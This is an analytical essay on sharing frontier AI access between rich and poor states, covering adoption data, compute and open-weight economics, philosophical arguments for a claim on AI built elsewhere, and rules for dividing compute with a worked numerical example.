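# Sharing access to frontier AI between rich and poor states: guaranteed floors and conditions on use

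## Who has frontier AI, and the forms in which access can be given

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model is a single program that can draft a contract, find a fault in software or suggest why a maize plant is sick, without being designed specifically for any of those jobs. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. A few companies build these models, nearly all of them in the United States and China, and people elsewhere use what the companies choose to sell or give away. UN bodies, governments and the companies have called for the benefits to spread more widely, often for different reasons. How the models work and who owns the machines that run them determine what a rich state or a company could hand over and what that would cost it.

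### Who builds it

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that encode what it has learned. Developers train a model by running it through enormous quantities of text, images and code while software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, put some of the largest known training sets at more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 128 million books. Training on that scale takes compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. A finished model also needs compute each time it answers a question.

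The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* traces where frontier AI is developed and where its hardware is made. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters in the United States; Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have theirs in China. A few other economies hold specialised parts of the supply chain. Taiwan leads in fabricating the chips, South Korea makes much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine costs $220 million or more.

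Money explains much of this. By mid-2025 the hardware in a single American supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had cost an estimated $7 billion. The World Bank projected that five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) would have about $775 billion in capital spending in 2026, more than Argentina's economy produced in 2025. Scale is also self-reinforcing, because companies with more users gather more data, and researchers move to where other researchers already are. The Bank concluded that most developing countries will find it difficult to build frontier models and will do much better to adopt existing ones or adapt them to local languages, crops and school curricula.

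### How a user reaches a model

People ordinarily get access to an AI model in one of three ways. Most open an app and type. Programmers more often use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the company's servers, and they pay by the token. If the developer has published the model's weights, they can also download them and run the model on machines they choose. The World Bank gives the example of a programmer in São Paulo who writes code with Anthropic's coding tool, drafts a report in an assistant from the French company Mistral, and then builds a crop-disease app on a DeepSeek model that runs on rented servers. A farmer who photographs her maize with that app doesn't see the model or the servers behind it.

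These routes differ in who keeps control. When access is through an app or an API, the weights stay on the company's servers, and the company can raise the price, close an account or pull out of a country. According to Dennis and colleagues, in January 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all closed to users in Belarus, China, North Korea, Iran, Russia and Syria, and some of them were also closed to users in Venezuela, Libya and Myanmar. These exclusions followed politics far more than income, since users in nearly every poor country were allowed access.

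Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model without the developer's permission or knowledge. (Strictly speaking, an open-source model also comes with its training data and source code, but a user needs only the weights to run it.) Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but it becomes outdated, and its owner still has to find the compute to run it.

### Where the users and the computers are

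The most complete figures on AI use come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code, such as a chatbot) during a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates this share for 147 economies, using anonymised usage data from Microsoft's own platforms and correcting for how many people have a device and for use on phones.

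Microsoft (2026) published the figures for the two halves of 2025. Those for the second quarter of 2026 appeared in a report that the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
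| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide and says that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South during 2025. That is right in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but relative to their starting levels, both grew by a little under 8% in half a year. The South does not seem to be catching up. At its recent pace, it would need more than two further years to reach the North's early 2025 level.

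The measure counts a person who asked a free chatbot one question the same as a person who works with the best available model all day. If people in rich countries buy more of the expensive subscriptions, which seems likely, the gap in frontier use is larger than the gap in the table. Coverage is also thin in places, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) carries a warning about Russia, Iran and parts of China. The table also groups countries into North and South, a rough stand-in for income.

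Middle- and low-income countries together hold 23% of the world's data centre capacity, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), although most of the world's people live in them. This figure overstates the capacity of the poorer countries in the group because it includes China, which the Bank classed as middle-income at the time and which has more data centres than any country except the United States. Data centre capacity also includes machines that host websites and store company records, so it is a rough measure of who holds the chips that AI needs.

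Private investment in data centres and AI is rising in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco despite unreliable power and weak connections, according to *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026) by the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm. But the money tends to go where electricity, fibre networks, finance and predictable regulation are already in place, and the poorest countries are short of all of these.

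### What there is to share

Benefit sharing usually means deliberate efforts to spread AI's gains across countries. Dennis and colleagues found three motives behind calls for it. Some people want to speed up growth and development in poorer countries. Others want to promote technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs without undue outside control. The third motive is geopolitical, since a leading state may share AI to win allies and markets, to draw other countries into common safety standards, or to make a dangerous race less tempting by promising the losers a share of the benefits.

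The same authors distinguish three things that a giver could share.

**Development resources** are the compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of model training that a country needs to build or modify AI for itself. Several states could, for instance, pool compute, much as European states pool resources for particle physics at CERN, and grant time on it to developers in poor countries. Sharing development resources best serves the motive of self-determination, because recipients learn to build AI themselves and can apply it to problems that foreign companies neglect. It can also serve growth if it leads to local AI businesses.

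**Access to systems** means the use of models that already exist. A company might charge less in low-income countries, as drug makers sometimes do. This form of access serves growth quickly, since a clinic or a tax office can start using a model without training one. It also serves geopolitical aims, because a government that finances its own companies' AI exports gains customers for them and perhaps some diplomatic support for itself. It serves self-determination poorly. The recipient comes to rely on a service that someone else can switch off, and a contract may forbid it to build a competing model.

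**Financial proceeds** are a share of the money AI earns. In their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis mention a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. This form fits the growth motive because recipients could spend the money on whatever they lack most, which may well be electricity. It does little for a country that wants a say in how AI develops.

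The motives can conflict within a single scheme. Suppose a leading state offers cheap access and hints that it would welcome votes in international bodies in return. A diplomat from that state may see this leverage as the scheme's entire purpose, but for a recipient who cares about self-determination, it is the main reason to refuse.

### Why anyone has to choose

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Computing time on chips is rival, because an hour used by a ministry in Malawi is unavailable to a bank in New York. A model's weights are not rival, because copying the file costs almost nothing and the ministry can run one copy without taking anything away from the bank that runs another.

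A good is excludable if its owner can keep people from using it. A model behind an API is excludable because the developer decides who gets an account, but the developer can't keep people from using weights it has published.

Access to frontier AI has to be allocated because compute is scarce and because developers recover the billions they spend on training by excluding those who do not pay. If AI consisted only of weights, and every developer published theirs, everyone could have a copy. Excluding people from something non-rival is wasteful, because they could use it without leaving less for others. A school that would pay more than it costs to run the model, but less than the developer charges, goes without, and nobody is better off as a result.

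This makes the forms of sharing very different in what they cost the giver.

Offering access at a discount can cost a developer almost nothing. It has already paid for the training, so an additional user adds only the cost of the compute for her questions, and if she would never have paid full price, the developer loses no sale. A company may even make money by charging poor countries less, provided that its customers in rich countries cannot buy at the lower price.

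Copying published weights costs nothing, but the developer gives up sales and permanently loses control of the model. According to the World Bank, firms open their technology when this raises their earnings in neighbouring markets by more than they lose in the market they open. Firms can revise that calculation, and Meta published several strong models before launching Muse Spark as a proprietary one. Developers also lose control over who gets a model's dual-use capabilities, which can serve attack as well as protection, because these come with every download.

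Compute is costly to give because the giver could have used or sold every chip and every hour of chip time. Dennis and colleagues expect leading states to resist handing over hardware for this reason. They think it is more realistic for states to subsidise cloud computing, which the giver can scale up, scale down or withdraw. A state can also give money, which costs it exactly as much as the recipient gets.

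Access to a model can also require costly compute, because models do better on hard problems when they spend more compute on the answer. A short reply to a farmer costs a fraction of a cent, while a model that works for hours on software uses a lot of machine time. Two countries may therefore have access to the same model, but one may have too small a compute allowance to get the model's best work. A promise of access that names a model but not an amount of compute guarantees much less than it seems to.

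### Will markets do the job unaided?

Ordinary commerce may bring the benefits of AI to poor countries, which would make benefit sharing redundant. Software spreads more easily than tractors do, and AI companies want customers. Dennis and colleagues themselves take this objection seriously.

There is evidence for this. The World Bank reports that the price of processing a million tokens with a model about as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell nearly 300-fold, from around $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, hundreds of millions of times in all. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, India shows more AI-related activity than any rich country in the Bank's sample except the United States. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, argued in the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline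 to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that poorer countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, and can do a great deal with small, cheap tools fitted to local conditions. The Center for Global Development likewise argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that governments too indebted for an expensive AI industrial policy can still adopt AI.

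The price evidence is weaker than it looks because it tracks a fixed level of ability. It shows that AI of 2022 quality had become cheaper by 2024, but not that the newest systems had. An older model may be quite enough for crop advice or school exercises. As the World Bank points out, it may not be enough for fraud detection and cyberdefence, because defenders have to keep up with attackers who use the newest systems available.

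The supply of open models is also less certain than the download counts suggest. Among newly released models that the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, classes as notable, the open share fell from 56% in 2020 to 40% in 2025. The share rose in 2023 and barely moved between 2024 and 2025, so the decline was less steady than the Bank implies. The share of releases also doesn't measure how many good open models there are. Still, a country that plans to rely on open weights depends on the future business decisions of companies it cannot influence. To run those weights at scale, it will also need either a foreign cloud provider or data centres full of chips that major powers control.

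AI companies have little reason to court the people least able to use AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using it. In some of the least developed countries, fewer than one in ten working-age adults uses AI. Language also holds adoption back. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text to train on, use is lower than income and internet access would predict. According to the World Bank, 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 27% in low-income ones. National averages also hide a gap between cities and the countryside. A study cited by Dennis and colleagues found that 47% of city dwellers in Sub-Saharan Africa were online, compared with 12% of people in rural areas. Access that a government negotiates may therefore never reach its rural population.

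These last facts show that commerce is leaving out a great many people, but those people lack much besides AI. A nurse whose clinic has no power cannot use a free account. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions among the things that limit what a country gains from access. A recipient's conversion is how well it can turn a unit of access into benefit. Where conversion is poor, money for power lines may do more good than model subscriptions.

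The objection is therefore partly right. Markets are quickly and cheaply spreading AI that is no longer at the frontier to people who have a phone, a connection and a major language, and a donor who paid for that would mostly be funding what would have happened anyway. Markets are doing much less for everyone else. They also don't guarantee anyone continued access, since a company that sells it this year, or that company's government, can stop the sale next year. Adoption figures cannot settle whether these gaps are merely regrettable or whether rich states and AI companies have a moral duty to close them.

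Sharing access to frontier AI raises two questions. The first is whether every state or its people should be guaranteed a minimum level of access, called a floor, however access above that level is distributed. The second is whether providers may make access conditional on how recipients use it.

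## Whether people in poor states have a claim on AI built elsewhere

Guaranteeing poor states a minimum level of access to AI would cost money, so defenders of the guarantee have to explain why anyone must pay. A company might pay out of kindness, but it would be free to stop whenever it liked. A moral claim is a stronger reason, because if people in Malawi have a claim on AI built in California, whoever withholds it wrongs them.

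*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the fullest argument that people in poor states have a claim on AI built elsewhere. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh both work at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, but they write in their own names. They argue that every person alive is entitled to gain materially from advanced technology, whoever invented it. They count technology as advanced if it transforms many parts of life and can do enormous good, as electricity did, and a gain as material only if people are actually in a position to enjoy it.

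They leave open how the benefit should arrive, and would accept free access, a share of the profits, or ordinary sales at prices people can afford. They doubt that markets alone will be enough. Still, this latitude deserves some attention given who employs them, because a company could accept the whole paper and still decide that its free chatbot covers most of what it owes.

The paper contains five independent arguments, which differ in how much they would prove. Some support only a guaranteed floor, because the claim is capped and ends once a person's basic needs are met. Others support an open-ended claim, which continues above that floor however well off the person becomes.

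### Human rights

Everyone has a right to certain basic goods, such as food, health care, schooling and shelter. If a technology is the only or best practicable way to provide one of these goods, people who lack the good have a claim on the technology. So if AI is the best practicable way to get a diagnosis to a village without a doctor, the villagers have a claim on AI. An earlier legal form of this idea is Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Latin American delegates championed this right in 1948 because they thought development depended on access to science.

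The obvious objection is that hardly anyone needs AI to be fed, taught or treated. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary for most ordinary uses, and rest their case instead on AI being the "best practicable" means of meeting such needs. They point out that mobile phones helped people in poor countries earn, learn and get medical information without the conditions and distortions of foreign aid, and without decades of waiting for institutions to reform. They add that the content of a right changes over time, because a minimally decent life includes more as technology makes more possible.

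This argument supports a claim to particular uses of AI, but not to AI in general. A right to health is a right to whatever best secures health, which for a clinic without electricity is a power line rather than AI. The point about changing standards is stronger. If AI tutors ever make good secondary schooling cheap everywhere, a child who goes without it will have a complaint that her grandparents did not.

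The claim has a limit, as the authors say, because a person who already has what her rights require can't claim more on that basis. But the limit can rise as technology improves.

### Beneficence

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented the obstetric forceps. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while mothers and babies elsewhere died in births that it could have made safer. In 1959 a Volvo engineer invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let every other manufacturer use the patent for free.

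Most people think the Chamberlens acted badly, and one need not be a strict utilitarian to agree. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on the moderate principle that people ought to do something extraordinarily good if they can do it with little sacrifice. Spreading the benefits of AI widely would be extraordinarily good and would require little sacrifice from developers, so they ought to do it.

Frontier models take billions of dollars and years of work to build, so it is doubtful that the cost is little. The paper answers that the cost should be compared with the gain, which here is vast. But if any cost counts as minor whenever the gain is much larger, a developer would have to go on giving until it was nearly bankrupt, and the moderate principle was supposed to avoid demands like that. The paper does acknowledge that some philosophers give weight to absolute cost.

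Training a model is expensive, but sharing a finished one often isn't. Beneficence is therefore a good reason to discount access and to release older models that no longer earn much, but a weaker reason to donate hours of frontier compute that the developer could have sold.

This argument may show that developers ought to share AI without showing that anyone in Malawi is entitled to it, just as someone who never gives to charity may be acting wrongly without wronging any particular charity. Any duty the argument establishes is also open-ended, since benefits to people who are already comfortable still count, though they are less urgent.

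### Circumstances of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a high-income country, and neither chose where to be born. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and that luckier people have a responsibility to reduce this unfairness. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that access to general-purpose technology has been one of the main causes of national prosperity. If these claims are right, luckier people should use AI to make people's chances more equal.

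The political philosopher David Miller (2005), in *Against Global Egalitarianism*, thinks that arguments of this kind rely on two senses of "morally arbitrary". People call nationality arbitrary because nobody is responsible for where she was born, then conclude that it is arbitrary in the sense that it should make no difference to how others treat her. This doesn't follow, because nobody is responsible for being born with a disability either, yet virtually everyone thinks that disabled people should receive extra resources because of it.

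Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not really answer this. They say that defenders of fairness may simply "dig in and hold the line", and that fairness need not be the only ground of the duty. But luck egalitarians have a better answer. They object to people being worse off through bad luck, not to different treatment as such, so they would recommend extra resources for disabled people. Miller's example refutes the idea that unchosen differences must never affect treatment, but luck egalitarians don't need that idea.

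Another of his examples is harder to answer. When a child goes missing, it is equally bad no matter whose child she is, and a stranger who knows something must tell the police. But her parents have reason to search day and night, and the stranger does not. So people can matter equally without everyone owing everyone the same. The luck egalitarian needs a further premise about what people owe each other simply as people to establish a duty to distant strangers, and intuitions about that premise differ.

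One may also ask why rich states should share AI rather than give money. The paper argues that they aren't giving enough money, so anyone who can help in another way should do so. That is a good reason for developers to share AI, but it doesn't show that recipients would have grounds to complain if they got something equally useful instead.

The claim is open-ended. It lasts as long as birthplace shapes people's prospects, although it grows weaker as the gap narrows.

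### The shared stock of knowledge

AI developers build on logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out, on publicly funded universities, and on text that millions of people wrote. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh draw two arguments from this. The first is that science is a practice that runs across generations, with a norm that anyone who draws on its shared knowledge should give something back. The second is that miners, teachers, transport workers and taxpayers today all help make AI possible, and people who contribute to a joint effort should benefit from it.

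The argument from the common store faces an objection from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued in 1974 that people owe nothing for a public benefit that merely falls on them, even if someone later asks them to pay. The paper replies that developers are not passive recipients, because they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. That reply succeeds against Nozick, but it leaves unclear what form repayment should take. A developer that publishes its research has put something back into the store. The paper calls for more, including investment in the health and education of the people who will carry science forward, but it isn't obvious that developers who owe a debt for using public knowledge should repay it by funding health care.

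A more awkward problem for the argument from present contributions is that the people who contributed most to AI probably live mainly in rich countries. They wrote most of the English-language web, paid most of the taxes behind the research and staffed the laboratories. The paper quotes the philosopher John Broome's view that stronger claims deserve more satisfaction. By that standard, a rule that rewarded only contribution would give these people most of the proceeds. Many contributors have also been paid wages. According to the paper, miners and others received less than a fair return. This is plausible, but it supports compensating those workers, not necessarily their compatriots.

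Neither argument depends on need, so the claims do not end once basic needs are met. But a claim based on a debt is limited to what is owed, and it ends once the debt is settled.

### Unjust economic institutions

The remaining argument starts from the world economy. Principles of distributive justice, which concern how wealth and opportunities should be shared, apply to institutions that organise large-scale cooperation, back their rules with force and shape the lives of people who cannot opt out. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that the world economy does all three. They also think it is unjust by almost any standard, since about 650 million people go hungry and trade rules often shelter industries in rich countries while destabilising those in poor ones. Everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares responsibility for repairing it, and those who profit most or have the most power bear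 more of that responsibility. AI is a powerful tool for repairing the world economy, so the people who control it should use it to do so.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge makes a sharper version of the charge. In *“Assisting” the Global Poor* (2004), he calls it a serious error to think of duties to the distant poor mainly as donations and transfers. In *Real World Justice* (2005), he argues that citizens of rich countries are deeply implicated in severe poverty through the economic order that their states have imposed. On this view, they must stop causing harm and make up for it, beyond any help they may owe as bystanders.

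Even if Pogge is right, the natural remedy for bad trade rules is better trade rules, and AI developers did not write the current ones. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that when states fail to act, responsibility spreads to those who benefit and those who can help. That gives developers some share of the duty, but nothing suggests that their share should match how much AI they control.

The argument would be more direct if it concerned the rules that govern AI itself. A developer can exclude people from its models partly because states enforce trade-secret laws, copyrights and contracts. These rules affect people in poor countries, who never voted on them.

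If global justice requires only that everyone has enough, people in poor states have a claim on AI built elsewhere only until they have enough. If it requires equal opportunity across the world, their claim has no fixed limit.

### Does justice stop at the border?

The arguments from birth and from economic institutions succeed only if people can owe justice to foreigners. Cosmopolitans hold that principles of distributive justice apply among all people. Statists hold that full distributive justice applies only among members of one state, and that duties to foreigners are weaker.

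The best-known statist theory is in Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Rawls had defended demanding redistribution within a society, but between societies he defended only a duty of assistance. Well-ordered countries owe this duty to "burdened societies", which lack the political traditions, skills and often the resources to sustain decent institutions. The aim is for the burdened society to be able to run its own affairs reasonably under a liberal or at least decent government. Once it can, others may stop helping, even if it is still relatively poor.

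To show why a cut-off matters, Rawls imagines two free and decent countries with equal wealth and equal populations. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a "more pastoral and leisurely society". Some decades later the industrial country is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it plainly should not have to pay a tax to benefit the other, yet a principle of global equality with no cut-off would require payment for as long as the gap lasted. In a parallel case, the gap arises because the women of one country freely choose to have more children.

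The example is persuasive for the countries it describes. If one had built power stations and trained engineers to use AI while the other chose not to, the gap between them would not be unjust. But few actual gaps arose this way. Malawi, for instance, did not choose leisure over building a frontier model. Rawls himself finds the appeal of a global principle "understandable" in a world of extreme injustice and crippling poverty, and objects to keeping it in force after assistance has achieved its aim.

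Critics also object that a girl born in the pastoral country is worse off because of a choice her grandparents made. Miller attributes this challenge to Pogge and the cosmopolitan Charles Beitz, among others, and answers that nobody could protect her fully without ending national self-determination. Populations renew themselves continuously, so there is no moment between generations at which to restore equality, and a central authority would have to take every decision that affected people's life chances. This is a strong argument against keeping opportunities exactly equal, but it doesn't justify every gap, however large.

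Beitz had proposed two global principles in 1979. The first, for a world without trade, was that countries rich in natural resources should share with those that have few, so that every society has a fair chance to build just institutions. The second, for a world with trade, extended Rawls's domestic principle to inequalities between countries, which should benefit the worst off. Rawls replied that natural resources matter much less than political culture, citing Japan, which prospered with few resources, and Argentina, which struggled despite having many. Frontier AI fits neither explanation well, because a small, poor country could have excellent government and still lack the capital and chips to train a frontier model. Rawls could answer that such a country doesn't need a frontier model to be well ordered, which is probably true for now.

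Other statists start from coercion. Thomas Nagel, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), argued that a state forces laws on its citizens in their own name, and so owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. He thought that only the nation-state coerces people in this way. In a passage that the *Mises Review* quotes, he writes that in Rawls's theory the objection to arbitrary inequality "gets a foothold only because of the societal context". Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, reduce his thesis to the claim that there is no justice outside the state, and dispute it. Pomona College's class notes *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) raise an odd consequence of Nagel's view, which is that the case for equality would be weaker under a dictatorship because its subjects have less responsibility for the laws.

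Blake (2001), in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy*, bases a similar limit on the value of running one's own life. He argues that liberals have reason to care about relative shares only among people who live under the same coercive state. This leaves room for duties about how much foreigners have in absolute terms, but not relative to us. Caney (2015), in *Coercion, Justification, and Inequality*, replies that it is unjust for some people to have vastly better opportunities than others, and that egalitarian principles apply to the whole world. Caney's position seems better on this narrow point. Coercion may explain why a state must justify its laws to its own citizens, but it doesn't follow that inequalities between people who don't share a state need no justification.

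Miller relies on nationality more than on coercion. He thinks global justice requires three things: respecting basic human rights everywhere, not exploiting the vulnerable, and giving every community the opportunity for self-determination and social justice. He doubts that anyone can define equal opportunity across cultures. We consider a village with a football pitch equal to one with a tennis court, but we don't consider a village with a school equal to one with a church. Both judgments depend on a shared culture, which the world as a whole lacks. Equal access to AI would be just as hard to define, since one country may most want a model that works in its languages and another a model that interprets X-rays. A guaranteed minimum avoids much of this difficulty, because people can recognise extreme deprivation without agreeing on a scale.

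Miller also worries about large material inequalities, mainly because they turn into inequalities of power. A country that depends on a foreign company's AI has less control over its future. So even a critic of global equality can support access beyond subsistence, provided it makes the recipient more independent.

Writers disagree about how high a statist minimum should be. *Global justice without end?* accepts a cut-off but places it at an adequate standard of living, which is more than Rawls asked for. *The cosmopolitan strikes back* (2011) argues that Miller's minimum shows too little concern for the world's worse off. Kamminga observes that even Rawls's more modest duty seems to require far more generous support for poor states than rich ones have given so far. All these writers accept that people abroad can have urgent claims, but they disagree about what duties remain once those claims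 have been met.

### What developers can claim for themselves

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give real weight to the fact that developers risked billions of dollars on systems that might not have worked, and that their engineers did difficult work nobody else had done. Article 27, which proclaims a right to share in science, also protects the material interests of authors. Luck egalitarians object to unchosen misfortune but can accept rewards for effort and skill. If contributors deserve a return, the largest contributors deserve a large one. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject a right to exclusive benefit, under which a developer could keep everything and shut everyone else out.

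Nozick would have resisted such a claim. In his view, people own themselves and their labour, and can acquire full ownership of other things. A developer that bought its chips, paid its staff the wages they agreed to and produced the weights would therefore not have to give up any of the proceeds. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that property differs from self-ownership because it restricts everyone else, and that libertarians have trouble explaining how one party's act of making something can bind people who never agreed to it. The reply is fair, but it applies to all property. If it meant that developers had no right to their models, it would also mean that a Malawian farmer had no right to her maize. It does show that property rights have limits, and that other people's needs can help to set them.

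Nozick was also mainly concerned with force. Someone who accepts his whole theory can still think that a developer morally ought to share, as long as no government forces it to. An unenforced duty would not be enough for a guaranteed floor, which has to bind unwilling providers.

The need to reward innovation is a more practical consideration, and an important one, because people in poor countries have an interest in future models too. If investors expected developers to give away each new system, they would finance fewer of them. But the reward can come from customers who can afford to pay. Full prices in Malawi would earn a developer very little, so the need to reward innovation is a very weak reason to refuse discounted access there. It is a much stronger reason not to release the newest weights, because customers in rich countries would download them too.

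### A country that contributed nothing

A hypothetical landlocked country has a population of three million farmers and herders. Its language barely appears online, so its people supplied almost no training data. None of them has labelled images for an AI company, and no metal from its soil goes into chips. The strength of this country's claim on AI built elsewhere depends heavily on which argument is used.

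| Argument | Capped or open-ended? | Does it reach this country? |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Capped, though the cap can rise | Yes, where AI is the best practicable means |
| Beneficence | Open-ended | Yes, where sharing is cheap |
| Circumstances of birth | Open-ended | Yes, with full force |
| Shared stock of knowledge | Not capped by need, but limited by the size of the debt | Doubtful |
| Unjust economic institutions | Depends on what global justice requires | Yes, if global rules bind or harm it |

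Gabriel and Kasirzadeh anticipate the problem with the argument from knowledge, and mention fishers, young children and remote islanders. They say that nobody can trace every contribution, so the best practical course is to let everyone benefit. That is sensible when we don't know who contributed, but in this case we do. They also mention an older idea, which Thomas Paine defended in 1797, that the uncultivated earth belongs to humanity in common. Anyone who uses its copper or lithium would then owe a return to everybody. The herders would then have a claim as part owners of the planet rather than as contributors to AI.

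The poorest countries tend to have the fewest people online and the least written text, so a scheme that based access on contributions to AI development would give the least to the countries that need it most. Contribution is therefore a poor basis for a guaranteed floor, though it may justify something extra for particular groups, such as underpaid data workers.

Of the arguments that apply to the herders, only the one from human rights is likely to win support from both cosmopolitans and statists, and it supports only a limited claim. Both groups can therefore agree on a guaranteed floor. People who also accept the open-ended claims will want more, and will need a rule for dividing access above the floor. That rule could be priority for the worse off, or maximin, which favours whatever arrangement is best for the worst-off party.

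### Who holds the claim

Most of these arguments concern people, though it is convenient to speak of what rich states owe to poor states. The arguments are about individuals who fall ill, are born in a poor country or do unpaid work that is used to build a model. For Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, a benefit counts only if individuals can experience it, even when a government or a charity delivers it.

Rawls, by contrast, holds that the duty to help is one that peoples owe each other, and that its purpose is a society that can govern itself. Two societies can both be internally just even though the worst-off people in one are poorer than the worst-off in the other. A cosmopolitan would want a transfer that helped the poorer group without making either society unjust, but Rawls is indifferent to such a transfer.

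For AI, the view that claims belong to individuals rather than states fits the facts better. Suppose a government negotiates excellent access, but only ministries and banks in the capital ever use it. The state has received what it asked for, but villagers still have a claim to access. The same reasoning applies to poor people in middle-income and rich countries, though their own governments have the first responsibility to meet their claims.

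States still have a role because someone has to bargain, build the networks and decide whether schools or clinics come first, and outsiders would do this badly. Miller's point about self-determination also implies that a political community has some claim of its own to a say in how AI is introduced into its public life. A government is then best seen as a trustee that receives access on behalf of the people entitled to it. It could betray that trust by using AI against them, which raises the question of whether access should come with conditions on use.

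### Who owes it

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe two ways of assigning the duty. On the institutional view, it falls first on a person's own state, and if that state can't or won't act, it passes outwards to whoever is able to help. On the interactionist view, duties fall directly on everyone, including companies, but each party has some discretion over how to meet them. Each should do its fair share, and perhaps more if others fail to do theirs.

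Either way, developers bear much of the burden because they can help. They could reasonably complain that this punishes success, since a company that never built anything useful would owe much less.

The complaint conflates who must act with who must pay. When a passenger collapses on an aeroplane, the doctor on board has to help because nobody else can, but that doesn't mean she should also pay for the drugs. Similarly, only developers can grant access to a closed model or release its weights, so that part of the duty is theirs. They should also cover the small cost of serving people who would never have been paying customers, and give back whatever else they owe for the public knowledge they used.

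Rich states in general should pay the larger bills, for compute, electricity and connections. The home states of AI developers have some special duties because they tax the profits and can block exports. They should not cut off a poor country without a serious reason, such as security. But if the duty to help the world's poor rests on the luck of being born in a rich country, Norway's duty is as strong as that of the United States, even though its wealth comes from oil rather than software.

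Relying on developers to volunteer would also be unfair to those that did, because a company that served poor countries at a loss would bear a cost that its rivals avoided. A common rule, with rich states paying most of the bill, would remove that disadvantage and make it harder for any developer to wait for the others to act.

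## Rules for dividing access, and where a floor fits

Cosmopolitans and statists can agree that every state should have a minimum of AI access and still disagree about how to share the rest and how much anyone should give up to guarantee that minimum. Philosophers and economists have several rules for dividing scarce goods, and a small example shows how much the resulting divisions can differ.

### Five rules and one example

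Two states with equal populations share 100 units of compute. Welfare, meaning how well people's lives go on average, starts at 300 in the rich state, R, and 50 in the poor state, P. Receiving x units of compute raises welfare by 20√x in R and 10√x in P, so each extra unit helps a state less than the one before. R converts compute into welfare twice as well as P because it has steady electricity, fast connections and people trained to use the models. Four units would raise welfare by 40 in R but only 20 in P.

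In symbols, state i starts at welfare bᵢ, receives xᵢ units and gains gᵢ(xᵢ). There are n states, and their shares must add up to the stock C, which is 100 here. The five rules are:

- Maximise total benefit. Choose the shares that make the sum of the gains as large as possible: max Σ gᵢ(xᵢ).
- Divide equally. Every state gets the same amount: xᵢ = C/n. If populations differed, the equal shares would be per person.
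- Maximin. Make the worst-off state as well off as possible: max minᵢ [bᵢ + gᵢ(xᵢ)].
- Priority weighting. Maximise a weighted sum in which a worse-off state's gains count for more: max Σ wᵢgᵢ(xᵢ).
- Maximise total benefit subject to a floor. Make the sum of the gains as large as possible while every state reaches welfare F: max Σ gᵢ(xᵢ), with bᵢ + gᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ F for every i.

| Rule | Compute for R | Compute for P | R's final welfare | P's final welfare | Total gain |
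|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total benefit | 80 | 20 | 478.9 | 94.7 | 223.6 |
| Divide equally | 50 | 50 | 441.4 | 120.7 | 212.1 |
| Maximin | 0 | 100 | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| Priority weighting (P's gains count double) | 50 | 50 | 441.4 | 120.7 | 212.1 |
| Maximise total subject to a floor of 110 | 64 | 36 | 460 | 110 | 220 |

The total is highest when one more unit of compute would do equal good in both states. That unit adds about 10/√x in R and 5/√x in P, and the two are equal when R has four times as much compute as P. So the rule gives most of the compute to the rich state, solely because that state makes better use of it.

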